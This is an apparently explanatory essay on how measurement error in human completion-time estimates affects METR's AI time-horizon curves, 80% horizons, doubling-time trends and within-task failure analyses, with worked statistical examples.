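# Measurement error in the difficulty axis of AI capability evaluations

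## Capability curves and the uncertain quantity on their horizontal axis

A capability curve plots an AI model's performance, usually a success rate or test score, against the difficulty of the tasks or the amount of computation used to train the model. The measure of difficulty is either the time a task takes a human or a score computed from test results. Researchers use these curves to compare AI models and to forecast later ones. But all of these quantities on the horizontal axis, or difficulty axis, are estimates, and errors in them change the shape of the curve and the values people read off it. Statisticians call this general problem measurement error in an explanatory variable, and have worked on it for over a century.

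METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known capability curves. Each of its tasks has a recorded time, which is the human completion time assigned to it, and these times range from one second to 20 hours. A recorded time of 20 hours is very likely an estimate. When METR released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The times for the other 26 are estimates, typically made by a researcher who may have asked an expert or looked at how long similar tasks took. If a software task has a recorded time of 20 hours but a suitable person would need only eight, an AI model that completes it gets too much credit.

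These few tasks matter a lot for the strongest AI models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributed part of the noise to "guesstimated" human times for long tasks. Since May 2026, METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR's November 2026 update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. Because these times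 are also estimates, adding longer tasks does not remove the problem.

### How METR builds its curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which needs a collection of tasks that a program can score. The paper's collection had 170 tasks: 97 from the HCAST set (mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity), seven machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench set, and 66 single-step items that take seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Version 1.1 of the collection has 228 tasks.

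METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and pays bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. A task's recorded time is the geometric mean of its successful baselines. This is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so two hours and eight hours average to four hours rather than five. Kwa and colleagues chose it because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted AI success better than the ordinary mean did. Their paper used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours, but relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

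Next the AI model tries each task about eight times in the paper and six in METR's later practice, using software that lets it run commands and edit files. METR counts each run as a success or a failure, using human performance as the pass mark for tasks with a continuous score.

The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to those successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

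Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success on a task with recorded time $t$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure picks $h$ and $\beta$ for each AI model separately, choosing the pair that makes the observed results most probable, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon: the human task length at which METR predicts the AI model will succeed half the time. The slope $\beta$ is how fast the log-odds of success fall as the logarithm of task length rises. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the $t$ at which $\beta(\log h - \log t) = \log 4$. Solving for $t$ gives

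$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of success are then $h/t$. On a one-hour task they are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is one hour. On the task recorded at 20 hours they are 1 to 5, a 17% chance. If the same task were recorded at eight hours, they would be 1 to 2, a 33% chance, so a success raises the fitted $h$ more under the 20-hour label. If $h$ stays at four hours but the slope is halved to 0.5, the 80% horizon falls to a sixteenth of $h$, which is 15 minutes. An evaluator who gets the 50% horizon right but the slope wrong can therefore still be off by a factor of four on the 80% horizon.

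METR's problem with the slope had a different cause. Until March 2026, its code penalized steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The penalty had also generally lowered 80% horizons.

A 50% time horizon of four hours means that an AI model is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a human four hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is evidently only a partial guide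 to how hard a task is for an AI model.

### Difficulty scores and training compute

One response is to let the AI models' own results set the difficulties. Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, and estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together from right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version, test-taker $i$ answers item $j$ correctly with probability

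$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is ability and $b_j$ is difficulty. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply an item separates the able from the less able:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

METR's formula is similar, but Kwa and colleagues replace $b_j$ with the logarithm of human time and $\theta_i$ with the logarithm of the horizon, and they attach the slope to the AI model instead of the task. They did this for practical reasons. In IRT, one AI model's score may depend on how the others did, since everyone's answers are used to estimate the difficulties, and the resulting abilities have no natural unit. The difficulty estimates are also uncertain. If every AI model fails an item, the data give little more than a lower bound on its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026)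 compares the two approaches by refitting data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models with IRT and with flexible curves. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, and was close to linear in log time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Other graphs put training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, on the horizontal axis. Each point is an AI model rather than a task, and the curve shows how a benchmark score rises with compute. Compute is attractive for forecasting because its growth has been steady and large. Kwa and colleagues estimate that it grew by a factor of 10,000 or more between GPT-2 and the leading language models of early 2025. When a developer doesn't publish the figure, outsiders have to estimate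 it, and therefore the point's horizontal position, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

### Kinds of error and what they do

The effect of a measurement error depends on how it arises. Classical error adds a random amount, unrelated to the true value, as when a bathroom scale reads a little high or low. A task time recorded from a single baseline is similar. The true time is the typical time we would get from timing an unlimited number of suitable people, and the one person METR hired happened to be faster or slower. Human times vary by factors rather than by fixed numbers of minutes, so the error multiplies the true time, which becomes addition on a logarithmic axis. Classical error makes recorded values more spread out than true ones.

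Berkson error occurs when the recorded value is set first and the true values scatter around it, so the true values are more spread out than the recorded ones. For example, a bakery labels every loaf 800 grams, but the actual loaves weigh 780 or 815. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this error in the 1950 paper "Are There Two Regressions?", thinking of experimenters who set a quantity to a target value and then record the target. RE-Bench looks like an example. METR asked people to score as well as they could in eight hours, then recorded eight hours for every task. The tasks presumably differ in length, but the axis doesn't show the differences. If their true times centre on eight hours, the error is Berkson error.

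The error in the 20-hour estimate could be classical or Berkson-like, and we can't tell which from the recorded number alone. The error is classical if the researcher's guesses fall randomly above and below the true value. It is closer to Berkson error if the researcher knows that long guesses tend to be too high and adjusts the estimate towards the usual value for such tasks.

For classical error there is a standard summary of how bad things are, the reliability ratio:

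$$\kappa = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of recorded values}}$$

$\kappa$ is the share of the variance in the recorded numbers that comes from real differences. If a scale has a typical error of half a kilogram and adults' weights vary by perhaps 15 kilograms, almost all the variation in the readings is real and $\kappa$ is above 0.99. For newborn babies, whose weights vary by about half a kilogram, $\kappa$ drops to 0.5 on the same scale because their weights are more alike. METR's tasks are similar. In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa noted that their lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so there is plenty of real variation across the whole suite. Between eight hours and 30 hours, the factor is less than four. Errors that hardly matter when comparing GPT-2 with a recent AI model can therefore exceed the differences among the long tasks, which are the ones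 that distinguish recent models from each other.

Attenuation is the flattening of a fitted slope caused by error in the horizontal variable. For example, if students' exam marks are plotted against the hours they say they revised, the fitted line comes out flatter than the real relationship. Some students who report 20 hours really did 12, and their marks lower the 20-hour average, while some who report five hours did ten and raise the five-hour average. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that measurement error weakens correlations in this way, and he gave a formula for correcting it. Classical error shrinks the slope of a straight line by the factor $\kappa$ on average. Berkson error leaves a straight line's slope correct on average, but it can bias the slope of a logistic curve.

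The student who comes top in one exam usually does a little worse in the next, because coming top took some luck as well as ability. This effect, called regression to the mean, also applies to task times. A task with one of the longest recorded times in a suite probably got there partly because its time was overestimated. METR accepts this and thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are overestimates.

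Kwa and colleagues had earlier raised the opposite concern, that the recorded times for long tasks may be too short. They count only successful baselines, and often fewer than half of the attempts at long tasks succeed. The people who succeed may be the faster ones. Both arguments are sound within their limits, but this one can apply only to tasks with baselines, which in version 1.1 are five of the 31 longest. For the 26 with estimates, regression to the mean is the more relevant concern, at least to the extent that the estimates contain classical error.

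### From the curve to the trend

METR's most quoted result is a trend from a second graph, which plots the logarithm of each AI model's 50% horizon against its release date. A straight line through the points gives a doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues put at 207 days for 2019 to 2025. The task lengths on the horizontal axis of the first graph therefore affect the vertical values of the second through $h$.

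Some errors do little harm to forecasts. If every recorded time were double the true time, every horizon would double and the whole line would move up, but the doubling time would stay the same. In a worked example that extrapolated to AI models with a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving all horizons would delay the date by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. Errors that differ between short and long tasks matter most for forecasts. Long tasks have much influence only on the horizons of recent, stronger AI models, so an error in the lengths of those tasks raises or lowers the right-hand end of the line and leaves the left end where it was. In the METR post, Kwa credited his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the long tasks could have led them to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

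The trend changes when the suite changes. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the human time estimates of 26. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Most of these changes presumably result from the different selection of tasks rather than from errors in task lengths, but METR's figures don't separate the two.

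The standard calculation treats each recorded human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to isolate the effect of uncertainty in those times by carrying it through to the horizons and the trend. The intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. These results are reassuring about random error, but less so about error that grows with task length. If METR's stronger baseliners tended to get the harder tasks, the doubling time could be off, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

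## Deciding what the curve should estimate

Whether measurement error needs correcting depends on what someone wants to know. Suppose a company has a new software task, asks an engineer to guess its length much as METR's researchers do, and wants to know how likely an AI model is to complete it. The company can read this probability directly from the curve of success against recorded time, without correcting for errors in those times. But if it wants to know how the AI model does on tasks that really take people 20 hours, it needs to correct for the errors, because some of the tasks METR lists at 20 hours are probably shorter.

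### Predicting success or describing true time

Let $W$ be a task's recorded time, $X$ its true time, and $Y = 1$ a success. If the recorded time is related to success only through the true time, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid W=w) = \int P(Y=1 \mid X=x)\, f(x \mid w)\, dx$$

where $f(x \mid w)$ is the distribution of true times among tasks with recorded time $w$. The left-hand side is the curve that METR can observe, and it is the right target for prediction. Inside the integral is the curve of success against true time. Correcting for measurement error means working back from the observed curve to the one inside the integral.

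Suppose an AI model has a 33% chance of success on tasks that really take eight hours and a 17% chance on tasks that really take 20. If half the tasks labeled as 20 hours really take eight and the other half really take 20, the model will succeed on 25% of them. Anyone predicting its success on another task from the same source with a 20-hour label should therefore predict 25%, and should predict 17% only if they know that the task really takes 20 hours.

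In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) tested this reasoning on logistic regression. They had medical predictions in mind, where one hospital might weigh its patients and another might ask them their weight. They fitted a curve to 2,000 simulated patients, tested it on 2,000 more, and repeated this 10,000 times for each scenario. Their calibration slope is 1 when predictions are about as spread out as they should be, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too close to the average. Equally noisy measurements in both groups made the predictions less sharp but left the slope at 1. With noisier measurements in the test group, the slope fell to a median of 0.38, and with more precise ones it rose to 3.1.

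A company that relies on one engineer's guess will therefore get overconfident predictions from a curve fitted to carefully timed tasks. If it times ten engineers, its predictions will be too cautious. Using METR's timing method doesn't fully solve the problem, because $f(x \mid w)$ also depends on which tasks are common. If the company rarely has tasks longer than eight hours, a 20-hour guess is more likely to be an overestimate at the company than in METR's suite. Jiang and Ma (2024) make the general point in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that even someone who knows the true curve and the error distribution exactly can't predict success from a recorded value without knowing the distribution of true values.

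When data are limited, fitting outcomes directly to noisy values may not give the best predictions. Jiang and Ma accept that this approach is valid, but in their simulations they predicted substantially better by also using what they knew about the true relationship. *MEBoost* (2017), which covers choosing among many noisy variables, cites the statistician Buonaccorsi's argument against correction when future measurements will be noisy too. But in its simulations, correction reduced prediction error even then. METR's curve would probably gain less because it has only one horizontal variable and two parameters.

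METR's best-known claims are about true time. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa treats the horizon as an amount of human labor an AI model can replace, and forecasts of a one-month horizon are also about real months of work. The uncorrected curve is therefore the wrong target for these uses.

True time needs its own definition, though. METR timed skilled professionals, and Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Using the ordinary mean of the baselines instead of the geometric mean would raise average times by about 25%. Counting a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would raise them too. More timing can't settle these choices, which Kwa thinks could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

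### Why held-out scores can't reveal the error

Drew Nguyen and Fithian, in their October 2026 refit of METR's data, define the horizon by recorded time. For AI model $j$ they write

$$p_j(t) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid T = t\,], \qquad \mathrm{th}_q = p_j^{-1}(q)$$

so the horizon at success rate $q$ is the human time $t$ at which the curve passes through $q$. But $T$ is the time in METR's dataset. For 29% of tasks it is an expert's value, because METR had no usable baselines. Nguyen and Fithian list accurate measurement of human time among the conditions for a meaningful horizon, and then assume that it holds.

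They compare statistical models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each model to four groups, and scoring its predictions on the held-out group. This is a good way to choose a curve for prediction, and it exposes curves that fit only the tasks used to draw them. It can't expose errors in the recorded times, because the held-out tasks have the same kinds of errors as the rest.

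A perfect correction would usually make the score worse. Take the 20-hour tasks above, on which the AI model succeeds 25% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The uncorrected prediction of 25% gets 0.188 on average. The corrected prediction of 17% gets 0.194, even though 17% is the correct success rate for tasks that truly take 20 hours.

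The same limit applies to the comparison in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Its author, Alexander Barry, left out one task family at a time and found that a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. This is useful evidence about the curve's shape, given METR's recorded times. To find out how wrong those times are, METR needs more data on them, such as several baselines of the same task.

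### Three sources of scatter

Some AI models fail tasks far below their horizon and complete others far above it. There are three reasons for this:

- **Error in the recorded time.** A task with a 20-hour label may really take eight hours.
- **Real differences in difficulty.** Two tasks may both take people exactly four hours, while one of them depends on reading a cluttered screen, which many AI models do badly.
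- **Chance between runs.** The same AI model can complete a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday.

On a logarithmic scale the three fit together as follows:

$$\log W = \log X + u, \qquad d = \log X + e, \qquad P(Y=1) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - d)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the error in the recorded time, $d$ is the task's difficulty for AI models, and $e$ is the difference between $d$ and the difficulty predicted from the task's true time. Given the probability of success, chance determines whether a run succeeds or fails. More baselines reduce $u$ and more runs average out chance, but neither changes $e$, because it is a property of the tasks. A correction for measurement error should therefore remove $u$ but not $e$.

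This is hard because $u$ and $e$ look alike in the results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks with the same recorded time. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its recorded time was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. But Moss treated the recorded times as exact, so the 4.7 includes errors in those times as well as real differences in difficulty.

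Chance is easier to separate, because METR runs each AI model on each task several times. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve, six runs at a 50% success rate would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. Such unanimous results would be much more common on tasks far from the AI model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, across all the tasks, about 60% of the sets of runs should be unanimous, but 83% were.

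So most of the scatter around the curve doesn't come from chance differences between runs. Something about the task, or about how a particular AI model handles it, makes the runs agree. A wrong label produces the same pattern. If a task labeled 20 hours really takes 30 minutes, a good AI model will complete it every time, just as it would a true 20-hour task that is easy for AI. The unanimity figures therefore limit how much of the scatter can be due to chance, but we can't tell from them how much of the rest is $u$ and how much is $e$.

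They also mean that six runs on one task contain much less information than single runs on six tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by adding a correlation between runs, which reduces the weight of AI models' repeated attempts at the same task. METR allows for it in its confidence intervals by resampling task families and tasks as well as runs.

### Failure within a task and differences between tasks

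Since success falls with task length, some researchers have used the curve to study how AI models fail partway through a task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI model has a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In February 2026, after further curve fitting by others, he concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion.

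Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks have a failure risk of 1 per hour and half have a risk of 0.1 per hour, and that these risks never change during a task. The average success rate is then 64% on one-hour tasks, 48% on two-hour tasks, 34% on four-hour tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks. It falls by a quarter between one hour and two, but by only about a tenth for each extra hour between four and eight. The risk seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

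Zhao generalizes this with a statistical model in which task $i$, of length $t_i$, has success probability

$$p_i = \exp\{-Z_i (t_i/s)^k\}$$

where $Z_i$ is how failure-prone the task is and $s$ sets the time scale. If $k$ is 1 the risk of failure is constant within a task; if $k$ is above 1 it rises, and if $k$ is below 1 it falls. Zhao proves that a logistic curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with every $k$ greater than or equal to $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. A slope like that leaves all three possibilities open, however precisely METR measures the curve.

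Zhao's method estimates $k$ from repeated runs, using the information behind the 83% figure. Two independent runs of the same task both succeed with probability $p_i^2$. Squaring doubles the exponent, which is equivalent to one run on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. In the example, where $k$ is 1, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 48% of the time, the same as a single run of a two-hour task. If the runs nearly always agree, both succeed almost as often as a single run does, and the estimate of $1/k$ is small.

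In the version 1.1 data, the 95% interval for $1/k$ lay entirely below 1 for nine of the ten leading AI models, which would mean that failure risk rises within a task. When Zhao used only tasks timed with baselines, this was true for none of ten models, and with only estimated times, for none of six. Smaller samples widen the intervals, which may explain part of the change, but the median of $1/k$ across all eligible AI models also rose, from 0.66 with all tasks to 0.78 with baselines only and 0.98 with estimates only. Zhao suggests errors in the human times and differences in the mix of tasks as possible causes, but doesn't establish either.

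Classical error in log time would raise $1/k$ by dividing its true value by the reliability ratio $\kappa$. Noisier estimated times could therefore hide a rising risk, which fits the direction of the medians. Berkson error would leave $1/k$ unchanged. The method also assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that longer tasks aren't inherently more or less failure-prone in the sense of $Z_i$. Zhao found no clear extra agreement between runs launched together, but the test had little power.

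Even a reliable estimate of $k$ above 1 would have two possible explanations. AI models' mistakes might compound as they work, or difficulty for AI might grow faster than human time across different tasks. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, for example by giving an AI model only the opening part of a long task.

### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

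Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length also create two versions of the 80% horizon, which Moss calls typical and marginal. The typical horizon is the length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

Suppose an AI model has a four-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 1, so that its typical 80% horizon is one hour. Suppose also that, at every length, half the tasks are as hard as average tasks 4.7 times longer, and the other half are as easy as average tasks 4.7 times shorter. The model then succeeds on 46% of the harder one-hour tasks and 95% of the easier ones, for an average of 70%. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones raise it, because success can't go above 100%. The average reaches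 80% when tasks are about half an hour long, which is the marginal 80% horizon. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel out, so the typical and marginal horizons are both four hours.

The gap was far larger in Moss's analysis. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of about 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss said that METR was computing roughly the typical horizon, and that its 80% figures were therefore too high by about a factor of ten.

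Thomas Kwa, replying under the post, disagreed. When METR fits its curve, the points near one hour include every run of every task with about that recorded time, whether the task is hard or easy. METR never estimates the average difficulty for a given length, so it can't compute a typical horizon. Barry agreed that METR's curve should be close to marginal. If tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon gets shorter without any separate calculation. A statistical model like Moss's, which gives each task its own difficulty, needs a separate calculation to account for this variation.

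Moss conceded that it had been wrong to call METR's approach typical, but still doubted that a curve could capture the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over the differences between tasks. Kwa and Barry have the better argument, because a curve fitted to pooled results estimates the average success rate at each recorded time, and that average already includes those differences. Nguyen and Fithian average over the differences explicitly, but they aim to estimate the same average.

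However, METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. METR acknowledges that improving on tasks near its 20% horizon could lower an AI model's 80% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks can also change the 80% horizon a lot. When Barry refitted the results for Claude Opus 4.6 with every failure on tasks under 15 minutes changed to a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

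In his reply, Kwa also separates the effects of timing errors and real differences in difficulty. Correcting METR's curve for errors in human times should make it steeper and raise the 80% horizon to the true marginal value. Removing the differences in difficulty as well would raise the horizon further, to the typical value. Kwa, Barry and Moss all think the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, so a correction should remove only the timing errors.

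Moss's results only partly fit this order. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes, above METR's 42 as expected. But Moss's marginal horizon was five minutes, and without timing error it should also have been above 42. Barry attributes this to Moss's use of one spread for all tasks, which counted errors in estimated times as differences in difficulty. Moss had already expected the gap between the typical and marginal horizons to shrink in an analysis that treated human times as uncertain. Barry's own statistical model handled estimated times separately and defined the horizon only on tasks with baselines. Its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's.

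This explains why Moss's marginal figure is lower than Barry's, but not why it is so much lower than METR's. METR's curve averages over the same errors and the same differences in difficulty, so the two figures should have been close. Kwa wasn't sure why Moss's figure was so low, and the exchange didn't settle the question. The gap may come from the shapes of the fitted curves. Until someone explains the gap, the 0.8-minute figure is weak evidence that METR's 80% horizons are too long.

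### Choosing a target

The uncorrected curve is the right one for predicting success on similar tasks with times recorded in the same way. A claim about how much human work an AI model can do needs a curve corrected for error in the recorded times, and should state whose time counts and how it is averaged. In both cases, the curve should reflect the real differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, unless the question is specifically about a task of average difficulty.

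## Measuring how noisy human completion times are

To correct for timing error, an evaluator has to know how far recorded times usually are from true ones. When several people have completed the same task, the spread of their times shows how noisy a single baseline is. The evaluator can also take a researcher's estimate of a task's length, made before anyone attempted it, and check it against later baselines.

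### The spread between people

Suppose three engineers complete the same task in two, four and eight hours. The natural logarithms of these times are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their mean is 1.39, the logarithm of four hours, so METR would record four hours. The logarithms deviate from the mean by −0.69, 0 and 0.69, and the squares of these deviations add up to 0.96. Dividing by two (one less than the number of attempts, because the mean comes from the same three times) gives a variance of 0.48. The square root, 0.69, is the log standard deviation. Since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2, a typical attempt is off by a factor of about two. The recorded time is more accurate because it averages three attempts. Its log standard deviation is $0.69/\sqrt{3} = 0.40$, a factor of 1.5.

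Three attempts are too few to rely on, so statisticians pool the deviations from many tasks. If $w_{ik}$ is the log time of attempt $k$ at task $i$, and the task has $n_i$ successful attempts with mean $\bar w_i$, then

$$\hat\sigma_{\text{base}}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k (w_{ik} - \bar w_i)^2}{\sum_i (n_i - 1)}$$

If two people took 30 and 90 minutes on a second task, their squared deviations add up to 0.60, and the pooled variance becomes $(0.96 + 0.60)/(2 + 1) = 0.52$, for a log standard deviation of 0.72. The second task's shorter length doesn't matter, because the formula uses only differences within a task. A task with a single baseline adds nothing to either sum.

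In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry fitted a statistical model of this kind to the tasks with more than one successful baseline. He assumed that each baseline is the true time multiplied by independent log-normal noise, with the same spread for every task, and got a log standard deviation of 0.78. About 80% of single baselines should then fall within a factor of 2.7 (which he rounds to three) of the true time. ErnestScribbler seems to have found a similar spread, since a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in that analysis. Horizons scale with recorded times, so the spread would be about $\log 2.3 = 0.83$.

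Barry judged the log-normal fit passable and saw no clear sign that the noise differed between tasks. But the tails in METR's public data are heavier than a bell curve's, especially on the slow side. Most attempts are closer to the typical time than the 0.78 figure implies, and a few are much further away.

The figure is probably too low for long tasks. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task and used only the successful attempts. If a task has a true time of eight hours, half of all suitable people would need longer, and few of them would show up in the data. The recorded times would therefore vary less than the times of all suitable people. Barry's check for uneven noise can't rule this out, because METR has so few long baselines.

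### Checking estimates against baselines

To measure the noise in estimates, Barry used tasks with both an estimate, made first, and at least one successful baseline. But the gap between the two has two sources:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log \text{estimate} - \log \text{baseline mean}) = \sigma_{\text{est}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{base}}^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of baselines and the errors are independent. If a researcher had guessed ten hours for the task above, the guess would be 2.5 times the recorded four hours. Part of that gap could have arisen because the three engineers happened to be fast. An evaluator who attributes the whole gap to the researcher will overstate the noise in the estimates.

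Barry's result was a log standard deviation of 1.05, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of about four of the true time and about 70% within a factor of three. Earlier, in a reply to Moss's analysis, he recalled hearing that for some tasks only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the average baseline. If estimates follow a bell curve on a log scale, that implies a log standard deviation of about 1.3.

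The two figures may not conflict. If 1.05 is the noise in the estimates alone and each task had one baseline, the raw gap should have a log standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.05^2 + 0.78^2} = 1.31$, which matches the 60% figure almost exactly. But Barry writes that he used the baselines as a "source of truth", which suggests that he may not have subtracted their noise. In that case, with two baselines per task, the noise in the estimates alone would be about 0.89. The possible variances therefore run from 0.8 to 1.7, a twofold range. The range matters because Barry used the 1.05 figure in a SIMEX correction, which adds extra noise to the data and extrapolates back to zero noise.

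The comparison also has a selection problem, because it includes only tasks that somebody finished. Some tasks have an estimate but no baseline because everyone who tried them failed, and those are presumably harder to estimate. Few, if any, of the compared tasks can have been very long, so using 1.05 for a 20-hour task assumes that people estimate long tasks as well as short ones.

The errors may not be independent either. Kwa and colleagues report that researchers based some estimates on similar tasks that had baselines. One unusually slow baseline may therefore make the estimates for a whole family of tasks too long. Barry's calculation treats each estimate as a separate draw, but errors shared by a family do not average out as independent errors do.

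### Where the noisiest times are

The 228 tasks in version 1.1 of METR's suite consist of 66 single-step items, 157 HCAST tasks and five RE-Bench tasks. METR's staff timed each single-step item three or four times with a purpose-built web app, and Barry treats those times as exact. The errors that matter are in the other 162 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at a task. But about 66 tasks, which are 29% of the suite and two in five of the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, rely on an expert's estimate. In the original suite, researchers estimated only 21 of the 169 times.

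Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, 26 rely on the estimates, compared with about 30% of the 131 shorter HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 between the two versions, while the number of long tasks with baselines fell from six to five.

Those five are probably the five RE-Bench tasks, which all have a fixed time of eight hours. If so, none of the suite's recorded times of eight hours or more comes from a person finishing the task, and Barry's figure of 0.78 doesn't describe the error in the five "baselined" ones. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

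METR has tried to add longer tasks. In April 2026, the post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why it hadn't simply added more of them. A METR researcher replied that the organization was working on it and had built a set of tasks called MirrorCode with the research group Epoch AI. These turned out to be less representative than the existing tasks, and AI models had partly saturated them during development. One MirrorCode task is to rebuild a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. That time is again an estimate, as are the times for the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update.

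### Errors shared by every baseline

Repeated baselines reveal only errors that differ from person to person. If everyone loses ten minutes working out how to submit an answer, every recorded time is ten minutes too long, but the times still agree with each other. A noise correction doesn't remove this kind of error, because it assumes that recorded times are right on average on the log scale.

The largest systematic error may come from METR's treatment of failures. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful baselines out of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks. They dropped the rest because many people seemed to fail for reasons that have little relevance to an AI model: they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted. The pay scheme added to the failures, because a struggling contractor could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving to another task. When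 Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to the baseliners, the human 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours.

ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%. How far to trust this range depends on why people failed. Someone who got bored after 20 minutes provides almost no evidence that the task is long, unlike someone who got stuck after three hours.

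Lack of context lengthens completion times. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repair jobs from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. For example, adding simple comments across ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. With a log standard deviation of 0.78, a factor of five is about two standard deviations, so ordinary differences between people can't plausibly explain gaps this large on all four jobs. AI models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. This supports METR's use of outsiders' times to predict AI success, but a company can't treat a time horizon based on those times as hours of work by its own experienced staff. The gap should be smaller on HCAST tasks, which METR designed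 to need little context.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. The recorded times for these tasks therefore overstate how long the work itself takes. If discarding failures also makes long baselines too short, the measured difference in length between short and long baselined tasks is smaller than the real one.

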